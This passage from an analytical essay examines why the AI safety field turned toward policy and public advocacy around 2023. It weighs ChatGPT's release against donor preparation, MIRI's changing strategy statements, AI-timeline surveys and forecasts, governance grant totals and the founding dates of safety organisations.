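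Mass movements also have tactics that a small expert field lacks. Campos and Schiff cite the animal welfare campaigner Henry Spira, who negotiated privately with companies such as Revlon while threatening them with hostile advertisements and demonstrations. They also discuss the *radical flank effect*, in which the presence of radicals changes how a company or government treats moderates. Radicals can help moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, or hurt them by discrediting everyone in the movement. AI safety barely had a radical flank before 2023, when PauseAI began its small protests.

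Campos and Schiff compare the field's unusual friendships to close friendships between environmental activists and oil executives. Those ties helped produce the extinction statement, but they may have discouraged funders from supporting campaigns that the companies would find too hostile. Safety groups also largely failed to ally with AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as bias and loss of privacy. These researchers should have been natural allies against the companies, but some of the best known, including Timnit Gebru, attacked the pause letter for its emphasis on extinction.

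This account helps to explain why so much of the 2023 response took the form of expert statements, summits and placements in government. It also suggests that public attention both helped and hurt the field. Culpepper's finding that business loses power when the public takes an interest should apply to any small, well-connected group, including a charitable one. Once voters care about AI, officials have reason to listen to unions, churches and parents as well as to the fellows placed in government. Some safety groups have since tried to broaden their support, though their new partners may not share the movement's worst fears. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content, and that labour unions and a conservative think tank have signed a declaration of policy priorities with its allies.

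### The trouble with the dates

Most of the prepared groups had existed for years by 2023. MIRI began in 2000 and turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) dates Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to 2012 and the Future of Life Institute to 2014. All three existed when AlphaGo won and when OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3, but governments did not hold a summit on extinction after any of those events. The existence of these groups therefore cannot by itself explain why the change came when it did.

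A defender of this view can answer that the groups were less prepared in earlier years. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, opened in 2019, and the fellowship came three years later. The field may have become strong enough to matter at about the time ChatGPT appeared. But its capacity had grown over years, while official interest jumped within months, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that jump had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

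The better evidence for preparation comes from events before ChatGPT. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses released government records to describe how Matheny, the Georgetown centre's founder, worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022 and hired Ben Buchanan from the centre. Buchanan became one of the main architects of restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which the administration first announced in October 2022. So someone from a donor-funded think tank helped produce a major AI policy nearly two months before ChatGPT launched.

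The evidence that donors shaped the policy is again weaker than the evidence about who worked where. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university. He said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner itself notes that his ties to the centre do not mean its donors dictated his views. Besides, the administration was trying to hold back China, a goal that already had plenty of support in Washington. Prepared people can evidently get a policy adopted without public excitement about chatbots if the policy serves a goal that politicians already have. Safety groups had no such opportunity to get policies on extinction risk adopted until 2023.

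Other donors also had people in place. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropic organisation of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a large investor in AI, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Researchers on AI ethics were well prepared too. Campos and Schiff note that government strategies on AI very commonly included long sections on ethics. If preparation alone decided what governments discussed, bias and transparency should have received at least as much attention in 2023 as extinction did. Warnings about extinction also came from Hinton and Bengio, whom no donor had placed in an office, and from the AI companies' own chief executives.

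### Where governments should have moved first

Preparation may therefore explain the content of the response better than its timing. ChatGPT reached most of the world at nearly the same time, but safety groups were concentrated in a few places, mainly the San Francisco area, Washington, Oxford, Cambridge and London. If this view is right, governments with more of these groups nearby should have acted sooner after November 2022 and used more of the groups' language about extinction, loss of control and testing the most powerful models. Governments without them should have responded later or relied on whatever they had already prepared on privacy, copyright or consumer protection.

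Britain fits this view, since Sunak called an international summit on existential risk within a year of ChatGPT's launch. But Britain is also home to Google DeepMind, so its government might have taken an early interest without any charity's help. News media also differ between countries. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, cites research suggesting that news media are often the main influence on the public agenda in countries such as Britain and Canada. A fair test would compare countries with similar news coverage and AI industries, and count the prepared groups and their staff in each before ChatGPT's launch. If a government without such groups to advise it acted just as quickly and described the issue in the same terms, that would be evidence against the view.

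The friendly and critical versions predict the same speed and language but different rules. If the companies were directing policy, governments should have adopted rules that suited the largest developers, and proposals that threatened those developers' profits should have failed even where safety groups were strong. If the prepared groups had influence of their own, they should have won at least some rules that the companies opposed.

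## When safety groups and researchers changed their minds

Safety groups may have changed course because they grew more worried about AI, or because they had more hope of being heard. Their strategy statements help show which it was, as do forecasts of *timelines*, the number of years until AI matches or exceeds people at most tasks.

MIRI's strategy statements are especially useful because it published one after each of AlphaGo, GPT-3 and GPT-4. But MIRI was more pessimistic than almost any other group, so other organisations may have weighed the same events differently.

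### A quieter MIRI after AlphaGo

About a year after the match in Seoul, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* announced that senior staff had shortened their timelines. It gave four reasons and said the list was far from complete. One reason was AlphaGo, which struck MIRI's staff because existing methods, given enough computing power, had gone within months from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best. MIRI did not think the program contained a great new idea. Its success therefore suggested to MIRI that reaching human performance in other areas might take fewer conceptual breakthroughs.

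The other three reasons were that AI research had become more exciting and better funded, that leading laboratories now openly aimed at AGI, and that the groups pursuing it looked more profitable. MIRI took these as signs that more talent would enter the field and bring AGI nearer, so attention from scientists and investors counted as evidence about the technology. This link is easy to miss if "attention" refers only to newspapers and voters.

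Staff thought AGI only moderately more likely to arrive by 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, and still thought it quite likely that nobody would have built it by then. People who were around MIRI in 2016 later disagreed about how surprising AlphaGo had been. One remembered the office as calm, since MIRI had been predicting this sort of thing, while another recalled that the timing had been a real surprise. The 2017 statement, written much closer to the event, fits the second memory better.

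MIRI responded by narrowing its outreach to OpenAI, DeepMind, a few safety research groups and funders. If AGI might come sooner, fewer new organisations would have time to enter the field, so the existing ones mattered more. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, handed much of the broad communications work to a colleague so he could spend more time on research. MIRI also kept its new research private for at least the rest of the year, partly to avoid helping anyone build AGI faster.

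AlphaGo was probably not the main cause of these changes. MIRI wrote that a 2016 paper on practical safety problems had already led it to spend less time on AI researchers in general and more on the ones it knew at the big laboratories.

Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that many of his colleagues were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress". They wanted to hire software engineers quickly, build AI on new foundations that people could understand, and keep the results private by default. Soares also quoted a MIRI board member, Anna Salamon, who described the institute as mostly leaving politics and outreach to others, and he did not dispute her description.

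Donations also mattered because they let MIRI do more research in response to its alarm. MIRI (2017) credited donors for its ability to expand. It had raised about $3.16 million that year, including a single gift of $1.01 million, and hoped to hire around ten research staff over two years.

### What GPT-3 changed in 2020

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) came out seven months after GPT-3. In it, Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

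The statement never mentions GPT-3. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) likewise attributes the cutback to the research making less concrete progress than expected. GPT-3 could have had an indirect influence, because Soares said the work was going too slowly "given our sense of how far off AGI may be", and GPT-3 could have made AGI seem closer to him. But MIRI had been writing about a deadline since at least 2018. The claim that GPT-3 changed MIRI's strategy therefore relies on a guess about what its leaders were thinking.

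MIRI did not turn to the public when its research programme failed. It considered hosting several different lines of research, committing to one new approach, or carrying old ideas over into new work, and was already pessimistic about most of what other groups were trying. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because of the pandemic, and had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year. At this one organisation, a failed research programme, a short deadline and a large budget were not enough to produce a public campaign.

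MIRI became more candid before ChatGPT was released. In June 2022, *2022 MIRI Alignment Discussion* (Bensinger, 2022) collected that year's essays and conversations, including Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. A similar set of conversations came out in late 2021. Both sets appeared on specialist forums, where most readers already cared about the subject.

Yudkowsky also saw little use in alarming the public. In September 2021, an anonymous participant in an online discussion asked him whether it was hopeless to stir up public fear of AI research. Yudkowsky questioned what a delay of a few months, or even two years, would achieve if everyone still died afterward. He also thought nobody could steer public fear once it existed, and imagined officials deciding that their own government had to build AGI first. Eighteen months later, he asked readers of *TIME* to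 support a worldwide ban. He was already about as pessimistic about the technical danger as he could be in 2021, so greater fear does not explain the change well.

### The turn to policy and communications

MIRI began to shift its priorities in 2023 and announced the new ones in January 2024, in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Its first objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Communications would support that objective, and research would probably rank below both.

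MIRI listed three developments behind the decision. First, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected. They already expected AGI soon, but the new models made some of them think that a dangerous AGI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. Second, the public and policymakers had been more receptive than MIRI expected to arguments about extinction. MIRI's examples included Yudkowsky's podcast interview in February 2023, before GPT-4 came out, and his *TIME* article the following month. Third, the Overton window had widened, even among AI researchers. MIRI cited the public warnings from Hinton and Bengio, the one-sentence extinction statement, and a Senate forum that year at which Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

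MIRI also said elsewhere in the update that it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. This matters as much as the three listed reasons, because MIRI's leaders had long thought an international ban so hard to achieve that even slow research looked more promising. One defender of the plan wrote in the comments that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they expected researchers to solve the problem in time.

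MIRI lost faith in its research in 2020 but did not see signs that governments might listen until 2023. Both changes mattered. In the earlier example of a safety group choosing between research and policy work, policy became the better choice once the probability of near-term human-level AI passed 40%. If research did only half as much good, that threshold would fall to 20%. But if policy work could never do more good than research, because nobody in government would listen, no probability would be high enough to favor policy.

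After this reassessment, MIRI wrote that the situation looked a little less bleak than it had a year earlier, and it attributed its new hope to the shift in public conversation. This suggests that MIRI was not simply frightened into action by GPT-4.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed research at MIRI, published her dissent from the plan in a footnote. She accepted that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought research was what MIRI did best. She wanted technical arguments, preferably backed by experiments, aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI laboratories. She expected persuading laboratories and building agreement among researchers to achieve more within one to three years than regulation would. A reader outside MIRI objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the technical problem, far too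 few to show that it was hopeless.

Thiergart got part of what she wanted. According to Harlan Stewart, who joined MIRI's communications staff in early 2024, the institute was setting up a team to study the technical side of regulation, and she was one of its first two members. But she and her colleagues had disagreed about what MIRI should do even though they had seen the same models and the same public response.

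### The same worry, opposite responses

In both 2017 and 2023, people at MIRI came to think that AGI might be closer or easier to build than they had supposed. They narrowed their outreach the first time and made it a priority the second.

| Statement | Latest major release | Main change in belief | Plan for research | Plan for outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AlphaGo | AGI is somewhat nearer | Expand into new directions, in private | Concentrate on leading laboratories, safety groups and funders |
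| December 2020 | GPT-3 | MIRI's main research is unlikely to succeed in time | Look for a better approach | No new campaign |
| January 2024 | GPT-4 | Technical solutions are less likely, and the public is more receptive | Continue, at a lower priority | Make policy and communications the top priority |

A shorter timeline does not by itself favour campaigning. With little time left, it can make sense to focus on the few people already building AI, or to try to gain time by persuading governments. In 2017 MIRI believed in its research and had little expectation that the public could help. By 2023 it had lost confidence in that research and had come to think the public could help.

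The comparison exaggerates the reversal a little. The broad outreach that MIRI reduced before 2017 was aimed at AI researchers, while the outreach it expanded in 2023 was aimed at politicians and the general public. MIRI had no earlier mass campaign to abandon. Even so, the contrast is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the evidence view, in which each alarming result moves a group closer to advocacy.

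Some evidence supports that view. In autumn 2023, a poll of most MIRI researchers gave a median of nine years to AGI, or roughly 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52 years. In 2017 the staff had thought it quite likely that AGI would not exist by 2035. Their timelines had shortened over those six years, but without a similar poll from 2021 or 2022, nobody can say how much of the change came from GPT-4.

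### What AI researchers expected

MIRI is one small group. Grace's group, AI Impacts, has surveyed many more people, all researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Its main question is when, assuming science continues without a major disruption, unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question is when machines could fully take over every occupation.

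AI Impacts combines the answers into one forecast and finds the year in which it reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecasts for tasks and occupations differ by about seventy years or more, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Small changes in wording affect the answers a lot, so none of these dates deserves much trust as a prediction. Changes between surveys are more useful because the main questions stayed the same.

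Between 2016 and the summer of 2022, AI researchers' forecast for tasks hardly changed and their forecast for occupations became later, even though GPT-2 and GPT-3 both came out in that period. Over about the next sixteen months, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the one for occupations moved 48 years earlier. This suggests that most AI researchers shortened their timelines at about the same time as the public discovered chatbots.

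This fits the attention view, but researchers may also have learned from using the models themselves. Many work on robots, vision or mathematical theory and may never have used GPT-3, so ChatGPT could have been their first long conversation with a language model. The surveys cannot separate what researchers learned by trying the models from what they absorbed from the excitement around them. AI Impacts also surveyed different people each time, drawing them from two conferences in 2016 and from six conferences and journals in 2023. Most of the people it contacted for each survey did not respond.

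### People who moved before ChatGPT

People who followed language models closely changed their minds earlier, though at different times. Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 had surprised most observers, himself included, because such a large increase in size still brought benefits. After seeing the model's early writing samples, one reader went from expecting an even chance of human-level AI within 40 years to expecting it within ten. Another, commenting on *GPT-3 Fiction Samples*, felt a surge of alarm but then decided it was unwarranted, because GPT-3 was roughly what they should have expected and any change of mind had been due a year earlier, when GPT-2 came out.

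Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared the computing power used to train AI with the amount of computation in brains and in evolution to estimate when AI would transform the world. She did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that her median was then about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. She moved the median to about 2040 in the update, which she published in August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT's release.

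Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions of future events, moved even more sharply that spring. One question asks when a single AI system will pass a set of tests that includes Winograd schemas and a school mathematics examination. In April and May 2022 the median answer fell from the early 2040s to around 2030. Several results had appeared in quick succession, including Google's PaLM, the model that shocked Hinton by explaining a joke, and DeepMind's Gato, which could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. These results drew far less public attention than ChatGPT later did.

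This is some of the clearest support for one half of the evidence view. Forecasters responded to technical results within weeks, when few other people were paying attention. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that summer could have seen the same results, but as a group their answers had barely changed since 2016. The people who changed their minds early were unusual in following the trend closely, and their forecasts had little visible effect on advocacy until the following year.

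The stricter Metaculus question is about a more capable system, which would have to be able to assemble a complicated model car, among other things. The median forecast for this question also moved much earlier after 2022, but then stayed in the early 2030s through 2025, even as AI improved and talk of AGI became common. This suggests that the forecasters were not simply repeating the tone of news coverage.

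Cotra's change of mind also qualifies Berger's later remark that the underlying progress had not surprised Open Philanthropy. At least one of its specialists had learned something between 2020 and 2022, though not from ChatGPT.

### How far to trust the stated reasons

In January 2024, MIRI explained decisions it had begun making almost a year earlier. By then it knew that the *TIME* article had been widely read and that senators were interested. When later events make a decision look well judged, an organisation can easily overstate how much public receptiveness influenced that decision at the time.

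MIRI also had a financial reason to present the change as a response to events rather than to failure. One stated aim of its end-of-year update was to solicit donations and find out what donors thought of the new plan (MIRI, 2024). MIRI suggested that the plan might be easier to fund than its old research because the argument was simpler and less technical.

MIRI's finances, however, make a purely commercial motive unlikely. It had not run a fundraiser since 2019, and it still expected to hold $16 million at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years. When it changed direction, it did not need new donors and feared losing some existing ones. Its first fundraiser under the new strategy, in late 2025, brought in about $3.4 million including matching funds, a little over half of its $6 million target. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that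 later gifts helped to roughly triple MIRI's reserves, but these came three years after the decision and were far from certain when MIRI made it.

Some of MIRI's statements are more credible because they did not serve its interests. A charity gains little by telling donors that its main project has largely failed, or that its new policy work is "very unlikely to save us". Reasons that a statement omits are harder to assess. MIRI's 2017 strategy statement attributed its new research plans to shorter timelines, while its fundraising appeal at the end of that year partly credited donations for the expansion. Neither document was dishonest, but a historian who had only the first would have missed the role of donations.

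Staffing and budgets are another way to check what a group says about its strategy, and MIRI's mostly match its statements. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the communications team had two people at the start of 2024, one of whom had joined full-time the previous September, and three more joined by the end of April. In the same year, MIRI closed the team that worked on its oldest line of theoretical research, according to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* by abramdemski (2024), who lost his job as a result.

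MIRI (2025) planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026, $2.3 million on research and $2.6 million on operations. Much of the research money was for governance work, and only a small amount of technical safety research remained. Total spending was about $7.1 million in 2025, close to its 2020 peak of $7.7 million, so MIRI had shifted its strategy by moving money from one kind of work to another.

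Memory is a weaker source than any of these documents, and even people who had followed one another's work for years disagreed about what the others had believed. A MIRI employee, commenting on the 2025 fundraiser, called the failed research push of "2020/2021" the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing. If this was the programme that Soares described, MIRI had started it in 2017 and was winding it down by December 2020. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a LessWrong post, presents Cotra's 2050 forecast as typical of Open Philanthropy's thinking and says that leaders who disagreed with her usually expected AGI later. In a reply, another writer doubted that her forecast had held up worse than Yudkowsky's, since he had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030.

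Even an accurate list of reasons does not show which was decisive. MIRI did not say how much each reason mattered, and it attributed the surprise about GPT-4 only to "some of us". The best evidence, though inconclusive, is what MIRI did at the end of 2020. It already thought that time was short and that its main research had failed, but it did not yet expect the public to listen, and it looked for more research to do.

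## When funding, staff and organisations moved

Grant records and founding dates show whether the rest of the field turned to policy and advocacy as late as MIRI did. Funding for this work rose in 2023, but it had been rising faster before then. If ChatGPT had caused the turn, funding should have stayed low until the end of 2022 and then jumped.

### Governance grants

A dataset compiled in July 2026 records 323 events in AI safety since 2005, including grants, foundings and major papers. Grants in its governance series, which covers work on laws, policies and institutions, totalled $0.4 million in 2018 and $1.5 million in 2020. They then rose to $3.6 million in 2021 and $10.3 million the year after, and by 2023 they had reached $18.4 million.

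The total grew 2.4-fold in 2021, 2.9-fold in 2022 and 1.8-fold in 2023. Growth was fastest in 2022, but ChatGPT was not released until 30 November that year. Funders usually take months to investigate a grant, so ChatGPT can explain hardly any of the growth in 2022.

Grants grew by $8.1 million in 2023, the largest dollar increase in the series, compared with $6.7 million the year before. The 2023 total of $18.4 million was slightly above the $17.0 million that the previous year's dollar increase would have produced, but far below the $29.5 million that the previous year's growth rate would have produced. The series therefore shows no clear break after ChatGPT. The early growth rates don't mean much, because one extra grant of $2 million more than doubles a total of $1.5 million.

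### The think tank missing from the series

The series also seems to leave out the largest governance grants of the period. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes a five-year, $55 million grant, awarded in January 2019, to launch the think tank CSET. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* called it the biggest centre in the country on AI and policy. Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021, then $38.9 million that August partly to expand its work on security and AI. The 2021 grants total $46.9 million, thirteen times the series' figure for that whole year.

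The compiler knew about the 2019 grant and elsewhere calls it the largest governance grant of its time. Its absence is most likely due to a mismatch in categories. Open Philanthropy filed all three grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", which it also used for technical research, and the dataset's yearly totals for Open Philanthropy may count everything under that heading as technical safety. The compiler could also have excluded CSET because it works on national security more broadly, but Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* counts CSET among its governance grantees.

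Adding the three grants back changes the yearly totals by amounts that depend on whether the grants are counted in the year of the award or in the years the money was meant to cover. CSET put its funds for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million, which fits the three grants' total of $101.9 million. As a simplification, the last column below spreads that total evenly over the seven years.

| Year | Governance grants in the dataset | With CSET counted when awarded | With CSET spread over 2019 to 2025 |
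|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $16.1 million |
| 2021 | $3.6 million | $50.5 million | $18.2 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 million | $10.3 million | $24.9 million |
| 2023 | $18.4 million | $18.4 million | $33.0 million |

Counted by award date, governance funding was far higher in 2021 than in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When grants are spread over time, funding grew by 37% in 2022 and 33% in 2023. It roughly doubled between 2020 and 2023, whereas the original series shows a twelvefold rise. Neither version shows funding starting suddenly after the release.

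Open Philanthropy awarded the first grant a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with the view that famous releases drive strategy. It expected officials to face more frequent demands for action if AI kept advancing quickly, and it wanted them to have good advice. It also worried that drawing attention to AI and security could lead to premature regulation. The grant was a large, deliberate investment in preparation, made when the public was paying little attention.

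The 2021 grants nearly doubled the money committed to CSET. They came after GPT-3, but Open Philanthropy did not give GPT-3 as a reason, and a funder that is happy with a young think tank might well renew its support anyway. Still, the grants show that policy funding could grow a lot without ChatGPT.

### Open Philanthropy's own totals

Open Philanthropy's recorded spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. AlphaGo's victory came in the middle of that period, but $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI for general support. Without that grant, the total was about $13.2 million, still twice the previous year's. The programme had only just begun and was growing from a small base.

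The recorded total peaked at $81.7 million in 2021, the year after GPT-3, but two features of the data weaken the case that this was a strong response to the model. Open Philanthropy's database records the full value of a grant in the year of the award, so the 2021 total includes $11 million for five years of work at a Berkeley research centre. And if the CSET grants were counted under technical safety, removing them would cut the peak by more than half, to $34.8 million.

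According to Berger, Open Philanthropy's grants to reduce catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. These grants cover pandemics as well as AI, so the figure doesn't depend on how anyone labels AI work. Nearly all of this growth came before ChatGPT. In 2023, by contrast, he wrote that this grantmaking "hasn't increased much yet".

The number of programme staff working on catastrophic risks grew more slowly than funding. It doubled between 2019 and 2022, so each person handled about three and a half times as much money. In 2023 Open Philanthropy began a large hiring round, which Berger expected to bring in ten to fifteen people. He also planned to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if good enough opportunities turned up.

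Open Philanthropy's grants showed little sign of ChatGPT's effect in its first year, but the organisation's hiring and plans show that it was preparing to do more. Staffing is probably a better early sign of a change in strategy than grants, because new grantmakers have to be recruited and trained before they can give money away. But ChatGPT was only part of the reason for the hiring, since Open Philanthropy already had too few staff for the money it was spending.

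### Two financial shocks in one year

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange and gave it away quickly. Its named AI safety grants came to $18.7 million by August, and a broader estimate puts the total at about $32 million. The grants included $6.6 million for Redwood Research, a new laboratory in Berkeley, and $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant out of language models. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some grantees had to give money back.

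A comparison of AI safety funding in 2022 and 2023 reflects the loss of a major donor as well as the arrival of ChatGPT. The Future Fund added money in 2022 and none in 2023, so the field's total could have stayed flat even if every remaining donor had become more interested in AI safety. Its money could also have raised the 2022 total for reasons unrelated to AI.

The Future Fund also influenced other donors' spending. In those months Open Philanthropy agreed to help buy Wytham Abbey, a large house in Oxford, as a venue for events on catastrophic risks. Berger recalled that FTX's huge commitments had made money seem abundant and had lowered Open Philanthropy's standards. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy raised its standards and asked the owners to sell the house. So the FTX boom also caused part of Open Philanthropy's growth before ChatGPT.

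The second shock was that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, held so much stock in Meta. By March 2024 they had recovered half of the loss. Open Philanthropy had paused new commitments on catastrophic risks and lifted the pause early in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, but its stated reason was that the Future Fund's disappearance had left better opportunities unfunded.

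Rising asset prices had increased funding in 2021. That year an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave MIRI $15.6 million, and the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than all the grants Open Philanthropy's AI programme had made up to then. Two years later the institute organised the pause letter. Many donors had just become much richer in 2021, though GPT-3 may also have made some of them more generous.

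The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn, is a useful comparison because it made grants throughout the period. Its grants rose from $5.45 million in 2020 to $19.4 million in 2021, fell to $18.1 million in 2022 and reached $42.3 million in 2023, when about $30 million went to AI safety. This is the best evidence from a private donor that money moved after ChatGPT, although Tallinn, like Open Philanthropy, also had reason to replace funding lost when FTX collapsed. The fund's grants had also grown by a larger multiple in 2021, before ChatGPT, than in 2023.

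Public funding is easier to date. In April 2023, Britain announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. That was more than three times the dataset's total governance grants for 2020 through 2023. No government had made an AI safety commitment of that size between GPT-3's release and this announcement.

### Counting new organisations

Founding dates depend less than grants do on one donor's fortunes. The 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time staff in the field used two lists, one of 70 technical groups and one of 45 non-technical groups. The totals below count the entries by founding year, after removing a duplicate entry. Some organisations are on both lists because they do both kinds of work.

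| Founded | Technical groups | Non-technical groups | Non-technical groups labelled as advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 and 2019 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 | 3 |

Twenty-three technical groups started in 2021 and 2022, compared with five in the previous three years and ten in 2023. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022, so almost all of the 23 must have been under way before its release. Technical research therefore expanded in the period after GPT-3, when the public had largely lost interest.

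Nine of the 23 are university laboratories, a student team or a single researcher, and a professor may start a laboratory simply because a university has hired them. The other 14 are freestanding organisations, including Anthropic, now a very large company, and Constellation, which provides shared offices. The increase is still substantial, but the groups are less alike than the phrase "23 new research groups" suggests.

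Policy organisations followed a different pattern. Four opened in 2020 and 2021, the years of GPT-3 and its aftermath, down from seven in the previous two years. The number rose again in 2023, when seven opened, although two of these were the British and American government institutes.

The contrast is sharpest among advocacy groups. Of the nine listed, two date from 2014 and seven from 2022 or later. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, started in 2022, before ChatGPT. PauseAI and ControlAI followed in 2023. MIRI, also among the seven, is an older organisation whose founding date is listed as 2024 because it announced its turn to advocacy that year.

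The labels hide at least one exception. Encode, a youth group founded in 2020, is listed under governance but campaigned from the start. It first opposed the use of risk-scoring algorithms in California's courts, so neither GPT-3 nor the fear of extinction explains its founding.

Technical and non-technical work look more alike when measured by staff numbers. Organisations dated 2023 or later employ about 40% of the non-technical staff in the lists and 38% of the technical staff. Many of the non-technical staff at these newer organisations work in government, including 50 at the European AI Office.

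### What prompted the new research groups

A founding date can show that a group started after GPT-3, but not whether GPT-3 was a cause. For four prominent groups, the founders' statements and previous work help answer that question.

Anthropic has the closest connection. In a March 2023 explanation of its strategy, the company wrote that members of its founding team had worked out scaling laws in 2019, while at OpenAI, and then led the effort to train GPT-3. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that GPT-2 and GPT-3 convinced him and some colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scaling alone would not make them safe. They left and started Anthropic in 2021. GPT-3 can't have surprised them as it did outsiders, since they had predicted its performance and built it. They were moved by the scaling trend, which they had seen before almost anyone else.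 They also disagreed with colleagues at OpenAI about how to handle it, which was a cause distinct from the technical evidence.

Conjecture, a London start-up founded in 2022, also has a clear link to GPT-3. Its founders included Connor Leahy, the student who had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. In July 2020, within weeks of GPT-3's release to developers, he helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to build an open version of the model. Most of Conjecture's founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, which would not have existed without GPT-3.

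The connection is less direct for Redwood Research. In its first large project, in 2021, researchers tried to train a language model to continue stories without ever describing someone getting hurt. This required a model that could write passable fiction, which only became possible with the GPT models. That fits the idea that better systems make new experiments possible. But one of Redwood's founders, Buck Shlegeris, had worked at MIRI, so disappointment with the older kind of research may also have played a part. Redwood also received large grants from Open Philanthropy, with $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, then half as much in 2023, when AI was constantly in the news.

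Paul Christiano's announcement of the Alignment Research Center in April 2021 is the weakest evidence that GPT-3 caused funding, staff or organisations to move. He had left OpenAI in January and was at first the centre's only researcher. He said he was optimistic about a line of theoretical work and thought the leading laboratories might apply the results within a few years. He did not mention GPT-3, and he had been working on making scaled-up versions of ordinary machine learning safe since well before GPT-3 existed. The model may have made that approach look more relevant to others.

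Large language models, or the scaling results behind them, were important to two of the four groups and useful to a third. None started because the public had become interested. All four had founders from OpenAI, MIRI or circles that followed them closely, so they were reacting to things most people had not noticed. This supports the view that technical evidence changed research strategy. It gives less support to the claim that evidence leads to campaigning, since all four began with technical work.

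### How much the numbers can bear

The counts of policy organisations are so small that a few entries could change the conclusion. If two more had opened in 2021, the apparent decline after GPT-3 would almost vanish. The contrast for technical groups is more reliable because it would take several errors in the same direction to overturn it.

Hindsight is a more serious problem, because a compiler working in 2025 will find groups that still have a website much more easily than groups that folded in 2018. The technical list includes only three closures, all in 2024, and omits Ought, which had millions of dollars in 2022. Earlier years probably had more activity than the list shows. The July 2026 dataset has a similar bias, since its compiler searched recent years in far more detail. Many of the dataset's new organisations also came from the 2025 lists, so agreement between the dataset and those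 lists doesn't confirm either.

Individual entries show the guesswork behind the staff figures. Apart Research, the group listed twice, has ten staff in one entry and forty in the other. A researcher at one Berkeley centre put its technical staff at about 18, but the list has ten. Someone at a Cambridge centre thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks. CSET is listed with 20 people although it had more than 50 full-time, which may be a fair estimate of how many work on AI safety or may be too low. These errors run in both directions, so they should distort the broad totals less than the entries for individual groups.

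Grant records also have gaps. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) initially reported a steady decline since 2022 in funding linked to effective altruism, the movement behind many AI safety donors. Jacco withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied figures for donors he had left out. One commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, so Jacco adjusted his figures to allow for grants that it had not yet published or never would. There has been more time to record grants from 2023, but a fall in the most recent years of any such series may only reflect delays in publishing grants.

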